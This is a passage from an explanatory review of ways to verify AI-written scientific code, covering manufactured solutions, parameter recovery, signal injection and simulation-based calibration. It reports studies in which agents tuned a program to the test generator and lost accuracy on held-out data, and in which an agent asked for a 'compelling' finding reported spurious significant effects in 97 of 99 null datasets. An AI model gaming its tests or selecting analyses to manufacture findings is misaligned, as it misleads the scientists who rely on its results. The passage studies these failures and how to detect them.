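For the Burgers equation, Cai and colleagues chose the function a + b sin(2π(x − ct)), which is almost the same as Roache's. They report results for six of the 18 Burgers solvers. Two first-order methods had observed orders of 0.99 and 1.00, and three second-order methods had 1.97, 1.99 and 1.99. The sixth is a spectral method, which represents the solution as a sum of waves. Its error should fall faster than any fixed power of h, but it had already levelled off at under one part in a million, so the test gave no useful order.

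They also tested the equation for steady flow through a porous material, known as Darcy flow. Over four grids, from 16 to 128 cells on each side, the error fell from 0.00112 to 0.0000175, and the observed order was 2.00 or 2.01 at each step. This result is relevant to all eight Darcy solvers in the bank because they use the same grid formula. However, they solve the resulting simultaneous equations in different ways, and the reported test used only one method, a very precise one.

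Cai and colleagues' quantitative results for the other six families are self-convergence tests. They acknowledge that manufactured solutions catch sign errors and wrong grid formulas that self-convergence tests cannot, and they describe more thorough verification as future work. The 1% error in the heated bar's coefficient is another such fault, since the solver still passes a self-convergence test with an order of 2 despite it.

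One of the bank's shallow-water solvers has "weno5" in its name, which normally refers to a fifth-order method, but the accompanying table lists a different, simpler method for it. The name may just be a leftover label, and the order test could help show which method the solver uses. If a scientist asks an agent for a high-order method and receives a simpler one under the same name, the observed order on a smooth manufactured solution would usually reveal the substitution.

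### Manufacturing problems for a coding agent

*GAV* (Generator–Agent–Verifier; Li and Mou, 2026) extends the method to supply practice problems for agents that write solvers. The generator is a statistical model that learns from simulations or measurements what realistic solutions look like, then produces new ones as continuous functions. The system substitutes each function into the equation to obtain a source term and boundary conditions, which it gives to the agent as a problem. The verifier keeps the function hidden from the agent, runs the agent's program, and reports the error and running time. The agent can then revise its program and request more problems.

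In the main experiment, the agents had to predict the velocity of a fluid in a square region with two fixed obstacles. After five rounds of development, the final program had a mean error of 0.10% on manufactured test problems. On the same problems, three established packages had errors of 0.35% (FEniCSx), 1.64% (COMSOL) and 1.90% (Nektar++). The comparison somewhat favors the agents' program, because they had developed it for this kind of flow, whereas the packages are general tools. Li and Mou also tested the program on problems built directly from simulations not used in development, and the error rose slightly, to 0.13%.

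To see how much the manufactured solutions contributed, Li and Mou ran a version in which a conventional solver computed approximate reference answers for the same problems. After three rounds, its program had an error of 0.99%, compared with 0.44% for the standard version. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of exact answers, because the conventional solver also used computing time. The error rose much more, to 5.2%, when the agents could see the starting velocities and forces only on a fixed grid of 64 by 64 points.

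In one of the other experiments, the agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, developed a program to predict properties of an electrically charged gas, using problems based on spacecraft measurements. Between the first and last rounds, the program's error fell by 73% on the generated test problems but rose more than fivefold on problems that Li and Mou built from measurements not used by the generator. The reference answers for the generated problems were exact, so the agents had probably tuned their program to the kind of solution the generator typically produced. Li and Mou saw no such reversal in their five other runs on equations of this type.

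GAV measures the size of the error, whereas Salari and Knupp's test measures the order of accuracy. An error of 0.10% shows that a program does well on flows like those in the test, but not that the error would keep shrinking on a finer grid. The heated bar with the wrong coefficient had an error of only 0.17% on its coarsest grid. Li and Mou deliberately choose realistic solutions, which makes sense for developing a program that performs well in practice, but the test could miss a fault in a term that hardly matters in those flows. A scientist who wants to use such a program on a different flow still has reason to run the older test, with an artificial function and several grids.

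## Can a fitting program recover parameters planted in simulated data?

Unlike an equation solver, a fitting program starts from measurements and estimates the quantity behind them, such as the copper bar's diffusivity, the rate at which a drug leaves the blood, or the effect of a job programme. Nobody knows the true value behind real measurements, so a parameter recovery test uses simulated data. The tester plants known values in data with the same size and noise as the real data, then checks whether the program recovers them. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020), a guide to fitting statistical models, calls this arguably the only direct check on whether a program's estimates of hidden quantities are reliable.

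### A drug leaving the blood

Suppose the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood falls as

C = A exp(−kt)

where t is the time in hours, A is the starting concentration and k is the elimination rate. The natural logarithm of C falls along a straight line with slope −k. An agent writes a program that takes the logarithm of each reading, fits a line, and returns k with a 95% interval. Each patient provides ten hourly readings, and each reading has a random error of about 10%.

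To test the program, the tester plants k = 0.3, calculates the ten concentrations, adds random errors, and runs the program on the result. With this much noise, a correct program's estimates typically miss 0.3 by about 0.011, so a single estimate of 0.31 is no cause for concern. The tester therefore repeats the exercise many times with fresh noise and calculates the bias and the coverage. The bias is the average estimate minus the true value. The coverage is the share of datasets in which the program's interval contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

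If the agent used base-10 logarithms by mistake, the estimates will average 0.13 instead of the planted 0.3. One simulated dataset is enough to reveal an error this large, but in a real patient's data, 0.13 could look as plausible as 0.3.

Other faults appear only at some true values. A program that searches only rates up to 0.5 recovers 0.3, but it returns 0.5 for a drug whose true rate is 0.8. The tester should therefore plant values across the whole plausible range.

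Psychologists often summarise the results as a correlation between true and recovered values. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* repeats a rule of thumb that a correlation above 0.75 is good and one above 0.90 is excellent. The program with the wrong logarithm would have a correlation of almost 1, because it returns about 43% of every true value. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends also plotting the recovered values against the true ones, which shows any bias and where in the range it occurs. *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, for example, reports very accurate recovery in general, but its program tended to underestimate medium and high sensitivity to reward and punishment.

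### How many simulated datasets are enough?

Measured coverage is itself uncertain. If the true coverage is c, its standard error over N datasets is

√(c(1 − c)/N)

For a true coverage of 95%, this is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 datasets and 0.7 with 1,000.

The difference matters for small faults. To build a 95% interval, a program multiplies the standard error of its estimate by a constant. That constant is 1.96 for large samples, but for a line fitted to ten readings it should be 2.31. If the agent used 1.96, the estimates of k would still be right on average, so a check for bias would miss the fault, but the intervals would be too narrow and would contain the true value only 91.4% of the time. With 100 datasets, the tester would expect about 91 intervals to contain it. A correct program would produce 91 or fewer about one time in 16, so the result would be inconclusive. With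 1,000 datasets, the shortfall from 95% would be about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Fitting a straight line to a thousand simulated datasets takes seconds. If each fit takes an hour, a thousand fits take about six weeks on one processor, so the tester may have to use fewer datasets and catch only the larger faults.

A fitting program's intervals can contain the planted values even when its estimates are poor. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tests AI models with a game about the sovereignty of Greenland, ran its fitting program on 100 sets of planted values. The 95% intervals contained the true value every time for all five parameters, which the paper interprets as good calibration. But the average error was between 56% and 106% of each parameter's range, and intervals wide enough to cover errors that large will almost always contain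 the true value. If the true coverage were 95%, all 100 intervals for a given parameter would contain the true value less than 1% of the time. The paper is cautious about the sizes of its estimates and relies mainly on their signs and rankings.

### Which values to plant

Wilson and Collins work through a model of how people learn. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. After each play, the model updates its estimate Q of that machine's value:

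Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is the player's learning rate. A second parameter, β, sets how consistently the player picks the machine with the higher Q. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players making 1,000 choices each, with different values of α and β, and fitted the model to each player's choices. Recovery was fairly good overall, but β was harder to recover below 1 and above 10, and in those cases the estimates of α were also worse.

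This isn't necessarily a bug. When β is zero, the player chooses at random, so the choices contain no information about learning. When β is 20, a player who has learned the true payouts picks the worse machine about six times in a million, so 1,000 choices are too few to distinguish a β of 20 from a β of 40.

Poor recovery at extreme values matters only if real people have such values. Wilson and Collins therefore advise matching the planted range to estimates from the real data or from earlier studies, and planting as wide a range as possible only when the model is new. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* draws its planted values from distributions fitted to its participants' estimates. This is risky with code that nobody has read, because a faulty program will also produce the wrong range. The program with the wrong logarithm would lead the tester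 to plant rates around 0.13. Ranges taken from earlier studies are safer, as are broad distributions like those that *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* used for its 200 simulated players.

### Finding out why recovery failed

According to Wilson and Collins, poor recovery means either that the code has a bug, which in their experience is fairly likely, or that the experiment is too weak to determine the parameter. Correct code can also recover a parameter poorly if the estimation method is biased.

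Gelman and colleagues give an example of data that are too weak. Some quantities, including the concentrations of some drugs, decline in two phases, one faster than the other:

y = a₁ exp(−b₁x) + a₂ exp(−b₂x)

Gelman and colleagues simulated 1,000 readings with errors of about 20%. The program easily recovered planted decay rates of 0.1 and 2.0, but it could not produce a stable fit when the rates were 0.1 and 0.2. In the second case, a single curve, 1.8 exp(−0.135x), stays within about 2% of the true curve over the whole range, so the readings contain little evidence of two separate rates. They could stabilise the fit only by adding prior information about the parameters.

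Removing the noise from the simulated data is an easy way to look for bugs. Most fitting programs should then return the planted values almost exactly, although a program that uses prior information may not. The program with the wrong logarithm still returns 0.13. Without noise, even a small difference between curves is visible, so the two-phase program should be able to find 0.1 and 0.2, though its search may still get stuck.

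More data also helps to distinguish a bug from bias in the estimation method. Suppose the program for the drug also estimates the variance of the measurement errors by maximum likelihood, a standard method. Even if the code is correct, this estimate averages 80% of the true variance with ten readings and 98% with 100. The error caused by using the wrong logarithm does not shrink with more readings.

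Some biases remain however much data there is. If the recorded times of the blood samples are off by about an hour at random, a correct straight-line fit underestimates k by about 11%, even with thousands of readings spread over the ten hours. Removing the timing errors from the simulation makes the bias disappear, which shows the tester that those errors caused it, not a bug.

Removing noise does not help a program recover individual parameters when the data depend only on a combination of them. When a patient swallows a drug, its concentration in the blood may depend on the fraction absorbed divided by the volume of fluid it spreads through. Doubling both leaves the concentration unchanged, so blood readings alone cannot determine either. The tester can fix one parameter at its planted value and check whether the program recovers the other. To spot such cases, Wilson and Collins suggest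 planting values that are unrelated to each other and checking whether the recovered values are correlated.

If the cause is still unclear, Gelman and colleagues recommend simplifying the model until recovery works and building up from a simple model until recovery fails. The fault should lie somewhere between the model that works and the one that fails. An agent can write the intermediate versions, and the tester only needs to compare their outputs.

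### When recovery succeeds but the result is wrong

A program can recover every parameter and still get the final number wrong. Sennhenn-Reulen (2025), in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)*, gives an example from forestry. A model predicts how much a tree's trunk thickens in five years from its current diameter, and allows for the fact that some stands of trees grow faster than others. A scientist wants the average growth of trees 30 centimetres across. The obvious calculation uses a typical stand:

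exp(β₀ + 30β₁)

where β₀ and β₁ are two of the fitted parameters. However, fast stands raise the average by more than slow stands lower it, so the correct formula is

exp(β₀ + 30β₁ + σ²/2)

where σ measures how much the stands differ. If σ is 0.5, the obvious calculation is 12% too low, although β₀, β₁ and σ are all correct. The tester should therefore compare the number that the scientist will publish with its true value, as well as the parameters.

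The simulated data can also be too easy. In medical records, sicker patients are often more likely to receive a treatment, which makes the treatment look worse than it is unless the analysis adjusts for their health. *When bad adjustment looks good* (Karim, 2026) examined Plasmode 0.1.0, a software package that simulates treatments and outcomes for patients resampled from a real dataset. A mix-up of rows gave nearly every simulated patient somebody else's probability of treatment. In one test dataset, this almost erased the link between patients' characteristics and treatment. Five ways of estimating the treatment's effect all looked nearly unbiased, including two that Karim had deliberately set up wrongly. After he corrected the row order, those two were off by 10 to 11 percentage points.

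Karim recommends checking that the simulated data contain the relationship that makes the problem hard, and rerunning the simulator with the input rows shuffled. He also found two faults that were invisible when the planted effect was zero, so a tester should plant other values too. If an agent wrote both the simulator and the fitting program, the two programs may share a mistake that no choice of planted values exposes.

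### Adding false signals to real data

Simulated noise usually follows the same simple assumptions as the fitting program, but real noise may include sudden bursts, gaps, slow drifts and interference from nearby equipment. In an injection test, the tester adds a simulated signal to real data and checks whether the program finds it.

*Scalar-Magnetometer Search for Ultralight Dark Photon Dark Matter* (2025) added a signal to raw magnetometer readings and ran the full analysis on them. The analysis ranked the injected signal as the strongest candidate and placed it within two frequency steps of its true position. This test shows that the steps of the analysis work together, but because the signal was deliberately strong, it doesn't show how faint a signal the program could find.

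Gravitational-wave researchers can inject signals into the instrument itself. Their detectors measure tiny movements of mirrors, which devices called photon calibrators can push as a passing wave would. This tests everything from the instrument to the final analysis. Two Einstein@Home searches, *High-frequency continuous gravitational waves searched in LIGO O3 public data with Einstein@Home* (2025) and *Einstein@Home all-sky "bucket" search for continuous gravitational waves* (2025), recovered all five injected signals in their ranges, including two that no other broad survey had found.

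A blind injection tests the analysts as well as the software. In September 2010, a small group secretly added a signal to the data of the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that the signal was fake. Astronomers also use injections to measure how many planets their software misses. A planet passing in front of its star dims the light slightly, so they added artificial dips to data from the Kepler space telescope and counted how many the search program detected.

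Injecting the same signals into simulated and real noise helps to locate a fault. If a program finds signals in simulated noise but misses equally strong ones in real data, the likely cause is how it handles noise. *Search Method for Continuous Gravitational Waves from Rotating Neutron Stars* (2026) injects signals into both kinds of noise. Real data can also test how several programs work together. *Likelihood-free inference for gravitational-wave data analysis and public alerts* (2025) uses signals that researchers had added to about a month of replayed detector data before running the data through the system that issues public alerts.

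When a signal is injected into real data, nobody knows what else the data contain, so an unexpected detection might be a false alarm or a discovery. The injected signal also has the shape that theory predicts, so the test cannot show whether the theory is right.

### Recovery tests on analyses by AI systems

Several studies from 2026 planted known values in data and gave the data to AI systems to analyse. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) compares coding agents on a search for 100 signals in simulated noise for the Einstein Telescope, a planned detector. The signals are loud enough that a working program should find essentially all of them, so the test is suited to finding gross faults.

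*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 100 simulated datasets with planted causal effects. Each model had to write its analysis program in one attempt, without running or correcting it, so coding agents might do better. Of the 426 programs that ran without error, 66 (15.5%) failed. Forty of these gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference answer, and 26 gave no usable estimate. With a tolerance of 10%, the failure rate rises to 27.2%.

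The reference answer was a standard analysis of the same dataset rather than the planted effect. The two differed by 10% or more in 58 of the 100 cases, since noise in a single dataset can move even a correct estimate. Using the standard analysis avoids the need for many simulations, but someone has to check that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues first compared the programs with the planted effects and found a failure rate of 56.1%. They later changed other parts of the scoring as well, so the new reference explains only some of the drop. In an earlier trial, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, so comparing their programs with each other would have missed the error.

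An agent can also write a correct program and still report a false finding. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, from earnings to health. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna was asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". It reported a statistically significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets, where a valid test should do so in about five. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up time and the group of participants after looking at the data. The results were similar with data from three real studies in which a placebo replaced the treatment.

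In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues planted a real effect on employment and had agents analyse the data in the same way. When they ran the resulting programs on new data with no effect, the programs reported a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, which is about right. The agents' code was therefore sound and would have passed an ordinary recovery test; the false findings came from the choice of analysis.

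The tester has to repeat the agent's whole task, including the choice of analysis, on each simulated dataset to detect this problem. A scientist can avoid it by fixing the analysis before the agent sees the data. For analyses that weren't fixed in advance, Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that involves rerunning the agent on random parts of the data to measure how much its choice of analysis depends on the result. In the simulated trial with no effect, the correction cut the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns per analysis.

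## How does simulation-based calibration test Bayesian code?

A Bayesian program starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data for each possible value. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities add to one, produces the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. For most realistic models nobody can write the posterior as a formula, so the program returns a few thousand random draws from it instead.

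Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate a quantity θ. Experience suggests a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the instrument's random error has a standard deviation of 2. This case is simple enough that a formula gives the posterior, which after one reading y is a normal distribution with mean y/5 and variance 0.8. A reading of 3 gives an estimate of only 0.6, because the instrument is imprecise and the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

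This pull can make an ordinary recovery test misleading. If the tester plants θ = 2, a correct program's estimates average 0.4, which looks like a serious bias. Simulation-based calibration, or SBC, avoids this by drawing the planted values from the prior. It also checks the whole posterior, whereas a coverage test checks one interval.

### Why the ranks should be uniform

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure:

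1. Draw a true value θ′ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y from the model, using θ′ as the true value.
3. Run the program on y and collect L independent draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ′. This count is the rank of θ′, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat the first four steps for N datasets and plot a histogram of the N ranks.

If the program is correct, all L + 1 possible ranks are equally likely. To see why, consider how often the first two steps produce a particular pair of θ′ and y. The rules of probability give

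p(θ′) p(y | θ′) = p(y) p(θ′ | y)

The tester follows the left-hand side, drawing a true value θ′ and then simulating a dataset from it. Drawing the dataset first and then θ′ from the correct posterior for that dataset, as on the right-hand side, would produce pairs with the same distribution. So for any given dataset, the true value is distributed like one more draw from the correct posterior. If the program's L draws also come from that posterior, θ′ is equally likely to be the smallest of the L + 1 values, the largest or anywhere in between, so each rank has probability 1/(L + 1).

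SBC is attractive for complicated models because the tester doesn't need to know the correct posterior. It does require a prior that a computer can draw from. Some analyses use a flat prior, which treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible, and SBC can't test these analyses unless the scientist replaces that prior.

Cook, Gelman and Rubin published an earlier version of the test in 2006. They recorded the share of draws below the true value, converted each share to a score on the normal curve, and tested the scores statistically. But with a limited number of draws, the share is sometimes exactly 0 or 1, which makes the score infinite. When Talts and colleagues tried this version on a simple linear regression in Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian models, it indicated severe faults, although Stan is extremely accurate on that problem. Gelman published a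 correction in 2017. Whole-number ranks solve the problem because they are exactly uniform for any number of draws.

### Reading the histogram

Now suppose an agent writes the laboratory's program and treats the 2 as the variance of the instrument's error instead of its standard deviation. This mistake is easy to make because Stan's normal distribution takes a standard deviation, while many formulas give the variance. Talts and colleagues warn readers that their own formulas and code differ in this way.

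The faulty program behaves as if the instrument were more precise than it is. It reports a posterior with mean y/3 and variance 0.667, so a reading of 3 gives an estimate of 1.0 instead of 0.6. If e is the error in the reading, the true value differs from the estimate by

θ − y/3 = (2/3)θ − (1/3)e

Since θ has a variance of 1 and e has a variance of 4, the mean squared error is 4/9 + 4/9, or 0.889. The program's posterior is therefore too narrow, and its 90% intervals contain the true value only about 85% of the time.

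With 1,000 simulated datasets and 99 draws per dataset, a correct program should put about 100 ranks in each tenth of the range. The faulty program puts about 133 in the lowest tenth, 133 in the highest, and 87 in each of the two middle tenths. This U shape is typical of a program that underestimates uncertainty, because the true value lies beyond most of the draws too often.

A posterior that is too wide gives a histogram with a hump in the middle. If the program's values are too high on average, true values tend to rank low and the histogram slopes down to the right; if they are too low, it slopes up. The shape therefore gives a tester who hasn't read the code a clue about the fault. But different faults can produce the same shape. Talts and colleagues got a U-shaped histogram from a regression whose code was otherwise correct, because they had simulated the true slopes from a prior ten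 times as wide as the one in the program.

SBC tests the method used to compute the posterior as well as the model code. The regression passed with Stan's standard sampler but failed badly with ADVI, a faster approximate method that Stan also offers. An agent could write every equation correctly and still choose a method that gives the wrong posterior.

### Chance and dependent draws

A correct program also produces an uneven histogram, so the tester needs to know how much unevenness to expect. Talts and colleagues draw a band that should contain each bar 99% of the time, and they suggest about 20 datasets per bar. With 1,000 datasets, there are 50 bars, and each should hold between about 10 and 32 ranks. With that many bars, a correct program will still have at least one outside the band in roughly one run out of three.

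*Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) offers bands that avoid this difficulty. The tester plots the cumulative share of ranks, which should rise in a straight line. The band is wide enough that the whole curve of a correct program stays inside it 95% of the time. That rate applies to each quantity separately, so a tester who checks 20 parameters should expect about one false alarm.

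The cumulative plot can also show faults that the histogram doesn't. Talts and colleagues tested INLA, another fast approximation, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 datasets, every histogram bar was within its band, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. They still considered INLA a good approximation for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country such as Australia, where it was about 0.1%. A test may therefore fail because of an error too small to matter, so the scientist has to judge the error's size.

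A correct program can fail the test if its draws are dependent. Most Bayesian programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each draw by moving a short distance from the previous one. Neighbouring draws therefore tend to fall on the same side of the true value, which pushes the ranks towards 0 and L. The histogram then has spikes at both ends and can look like an overconfident program's.

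The usual remedy is to keep only some of the draws. If 10,000 dependent draws contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the tester keeps every tenth draw. If too few are left, the tester runs the program for longer. Talts and colleagues found that discarding draws this way removed the spikes for a correct program. Spikes that remain suggest that the sampler is not exploring the posterior properly.

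### When the simulator has the same mistake

If the agent also writes the simulator and gives the instrument's error a variance of 2 there too, the ranks will be uniform and the program will pass. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) explains that SBC compares two implementations of the same model, one that simulates data and one that fits the model to data. Like any comparison of two programs, SBC cannot show whether the model they share is the one the scientist intended, or which program is wrong when they disagree.

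The simulator is often much simpler than the fitting program. In the laboratory example it takes two lines, one to draw θ and one to add an error with a standard deviation of 2. A scientist could write those lines, or at least check them, without reading the rest of the code.

Modrák and colleagues give a harder example, based on a discussion between Stan users. The model contained several positive shares that add up to one, sorted from smallest to largest. Simulating them is easy because the computer can draw the shares in any order and then sort them. Fitting them is difficult because Stan has no built-in variable type for them. The user has to construct the shares from other variables and work out a correction for how the construction stretches or squeezes the space of possible values.

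Modrák and colleagues tested three constructions. Two were correct, but the third had a correction whose exponent was too small by one. The resulting estimates were only somewhat biased, and the researchers think an informal check would probably have missed the problem. SBC found it fairly quickly, and the program passed after they corrected the exponent. SBC seems most useful for this sort of problem because the mathematics that the agent could get wrong appears only in the fitting program.

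### What the parameter ranks miss

The laboratory's specification might give the variance of the error, 4, rather than the standard deviation. If the agent passes that 4 to Stan, the program treats it as the standard deviation, which is twice the true value. A reading of 3 then gives an estimate of about 0.18 instead of 0.6. This is a larger relative error than before, but it is hard to detect from the ranks of θ. About 390 of 1,000 ranks fall in the lowest and highest fifths of the range combined, compared with 400 for a correct program, a difference well within chance.

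The test is so weak here because the program gives the reading very little weight, so its posterior is almost the same as the prior. The true values also come from the prior, so they rank uniformly among other draws from it. A program that ignores the data and always returns the prior has an exactly uniform rank distribution, so it passes however many datasets the tester simulates.

Many researchers had concluded that SBC could never detect this failure. Modrák and colleagues showed that it can if the tester chooses a different test quantity, the number whose rank the test records. Earlier work used only quantities that depend on the parameters, usually the parameters themselves. Modrák and colleagues also allow quantities that depend on the data, and they recommend the log-likelihood in particular. This is the logarithm of the probability of the simulated data for a given value of θ. For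 a single reading in the laboratory example, it is

−(y − θ)²/8

plus a constant, so it is higher for values of θ closer to the reading. The tester calculates it for the true value and for each posterior draw, and records the rank of the true value's result.

If the program returns the prior, its draws don't depend on the reading. The true value produced the reading, so it tends to lie closer to the reading than the draws do, and to rank higher. With 99 draws per dataset, the true value's rank averages 60.2 instead of 49.5, and 100 datasets are usually enough to show the difference. The table compares the four programs, with expected counts for 1,000 datasets.

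| Program | 90% intervals that contain θ | Ranks of θ in the lowest and highest fifths | Average rank of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 400 | 49.5 |
| Takes the standard deviation of 2 for a variance | 85% | 465 | 41.4 |
| Takes the variance of 4 for a standard deviation | 91% | 390 | 57.3 |
| Ignores the reading | 90% | 400 | 60.2 |

For a correct program, the last column should be between about 47.5 and 51.5. All three faulty programs are far outside that range, but only one has clearly abnormal ranks for θ.

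Modrák and colleagues ran similar tests on a model with two unknown means and three data points. When the program returned the prior, the log-likelihood showed large discrepancies after a few simulated datasets. The ranks of the means were strongly uneven among datasets with high readings and uneven in the opposite direction among datasets with low readings, so the errors cancelled out and the ranks looked uniform overall.

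A program that ignored only the first of the three data points took about 20 datasets to detect reliably. With 20 data points instead of three, the log-likelihood of all the data showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 datasets, but the log-likelihood of the ignored point alone still revealed the fault fairly quickly. Off-by-one mistakes often drop the first or last item in a list, so a tester could add the log-likelihoods of those two points to the test.

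The tester should calculate the log-likelihood from the specification rather than take it from the program. If the program skips a data point and its own log-likelihood skips the same point, the ranks will be uniform again.

Simulation-based calibration can similarly miss wrong relationships between parameters. Modrák and colleagues tested a program that gave each of the two means the right distribution but treated them as unrelated when they should have been correlated. Checking each mean separately missed the error. The check on the log-likelihood detected it first, and checks on the sum, difference and product of the two means also detected it fairly soon.

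The log-likelihood is not always the best test quantity. For the sorted shares with the wrong exponent, the smallest share and the logarithm of the prior revealed the fault much sooner. Modrák and colleagues recommend testing the individual parameters and the log-likelihood by default, plus a few quantities that matter for the research. They also prove that for any wrong posterior, some test quantity exposes the error. But the quantity in their proof is the correct posterior divided by the program's posterior, so a tester would already need to know the correct posterior to use it. They could construct wrong programs that pass several tests, but found it hard to think of any that might plausibly arise by accident.

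A derived quantity can pass SBC even if its formula is wrong. The mistaken formula for average tree growth in the forestry example would still give uniform ranks, because the tester would apply it to both the true parameters and the posterior draws. Sennhenn-Reulen therefore combines SBC with predictions for a stated population of trees, to also check whether the formula calculates the intended quantity.

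### Testing the program on the data at hand

Ordinary SBC averages a program's performance over datasets simulated from the whole prior. A scientist usually cares about one real dataset, and a program can work well on average but badly on that one. It can also fail on simulated datasets that look nothing like the real data.

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, propose a version that concentrates on the real dataset. The tester first runs the program on the real data and treats one of the posterior draws as the true value. The tester then simulates a second dataset from that value and runs the program again on both datasets together. If the program is right, the true value should rank uniformly among the new draws. The reasoning is the same as before, with the posterior from the real data replacing the prior.

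The second run has to include the real data. If the tester draws true values from the posterior but fits only the simulated data, even an exact program appears to be miscalibrated. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) shows this using a model with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and a single reading whose standard deviation is also 1. After a reading of 1, the correct posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Adjusting that posterior to pass the faulty test would change the mean to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 0.61.

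Säilynoja and colleagues tested their method on a model of 50 groups with five observations each. They wrote the model in two mathematically equivalent ways that Stan's sampler handles differently. Both versions passed ordinary SBC with 500 simulated datasets, but tests based on particular datasets found a problem with each. When the groups differed a lot and the measurements were precise, one version was miscalibrated for the overall mean and for the spread between groups. When the groups were similar and the measurements noisy, the other version tended to overestimate the spread. Stan also gave warnings about these problems in this example, but the warnings did not show which parameters were biased or in which direction.

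Ordinary SBC can also suggest a problem where posterior SBC finds none. This happened with a model of hare and lynx populations, using pelt records from 1900 to 1920. The prior allowed combinations of growth and death rates that the sampler handled poorly, but the real data ruled them out. Posterior SBC was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 datasets compared with 6.5 hours for 250.

The method may be most useful for neural networks that learn to produce posteriors directly from data. They do this almost instantly, so running hundreds of tests takes little computing time, but they lack the standard warnings that samplers provide. Säilynoja and colleagues trained such networks for two models of how people make decisions. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. When the test used real data, one had minor problems with one of two datasets, and the other was badly wrong about one parameter on both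 datasets.

Posterior SBC is less suitable as the only test of unread code. Säilynoja and colleagues assume in their examples that the model code is correct and look for errors in the calculation. Suppose the agent centres the laboratory's prior on 5 instead of 0, so that a reading of 3 gives an estimate of 4.6. Ordinary SBC would expose this error because nearly all of the true values would rank below every draw. The program would pass posterior SBC, because both runs use the same wrong prior and therefore agree. A scientist with an AI-written program should run ordinary SBC first and then use posterior SBC to check that the program also works on the real data.

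### Using the test to correct the posterior

Cai, Greengard and colleagues suggest going a step further and using SBC to repair a posterior that is too narrow. For each simulated dataset, the tester calculates

z = (θ′ − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the program's draws. If the program is calibrated, the z-scores should have a standard deviation of 1 across the datasets. If their standard deviation is 1.5, the program's posteriors are too narrow, and the tester makes them 1.5 times as wide.

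In a simple trial, they deliberately made a correct posterior three times too narrow, and the method gave a widening factor of 3.08. They then applied the method to ADVI's results for a well-known dataset on coaching in eight schools. The factor was 2.48, and after widening, the 95% intervals contained the true value 95.8% of the time. A factor of about two would have matched the width of the correct posterior, but ADVI also misplaced the centre by an amount that varied between datasets, and the extra width made up for this.

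The proposal is meant for approximate methods with known weaknesses, and using it on code with an unknown bug would be risky. The laboratory program that uses 2 as the variance has z-scores with a standard deviation of about 1.15. Widening its posteriors by that factor would bring the coverage of its 90% intervals up to 90% and make the ranks of θ uniform. This would hide the bug without fixing it, and a reading of 3 would still give an estimate of 1.0 instead of 0.6.

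### SBC and AI-written models

Results of SBC on Bayesian code written by AI systems are hard to find, whether the code is in Stan, in PyMC (a similar tool for Python) or for neural networks. Säilynoja and colleagues tested networks that do the statistical inference themselves, rather than code written by an agent. The closest work may be *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), which is about detecting and repairing misspecified probabilistic programs written by language models and cites Talts and colleagues.

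Other systems use different feedback. The coding agent in *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) writes a Stan model, runs it, and decides whether to keep each change based on how well the model predicts unseen data and on the sampler's diagnostics, which can show that the draws have not converged. *Multi Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (2026) presents agents that write models, interpret diagnostics and revise the models in response.

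These checks are useful, but they test different things from SBC. A sampler can explore the wrong posterior well, so the program that treats 2 as the variance would probably produce no warnings. Its predictions would be worse than a correct program's because it underestimates the noise, but an agent might notice this only if it also tried a better version. Good predictions also don't show that an agent has implemented the model the scientist asked for, since a different model may predict equally well.

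SBC would be a natural test for agents that translate existing models. *Alchemize* (2026), a blog post about a PyMC Labs project, discusses using language models to turn statistical models into faster code in languages such as Rust and C++, and says chatbots are very good at translation. A translator can easily confuse a variance with a standard deviation when the two languages have different conventions. To check for such errors, the scientist could simulate data from the original model, run the translated program on them, and check the ranks of both the parameters and the log-likelihood. The R package SBC implements Modrák and colleagues' methods, so the agent could set up most of the test, as long as the prior and the simulator come from the original model rather than the agent's translation.

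## What can be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Manufactured solutions and planted parameters test a program on problems the tester made up. The problem the scientist wants to solve usually has no known answer. But the scientist often knows a property the answer must have, such as that no concentration can be negative, and can check for it on every run, including the ones that go into a paper.

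### Invariants

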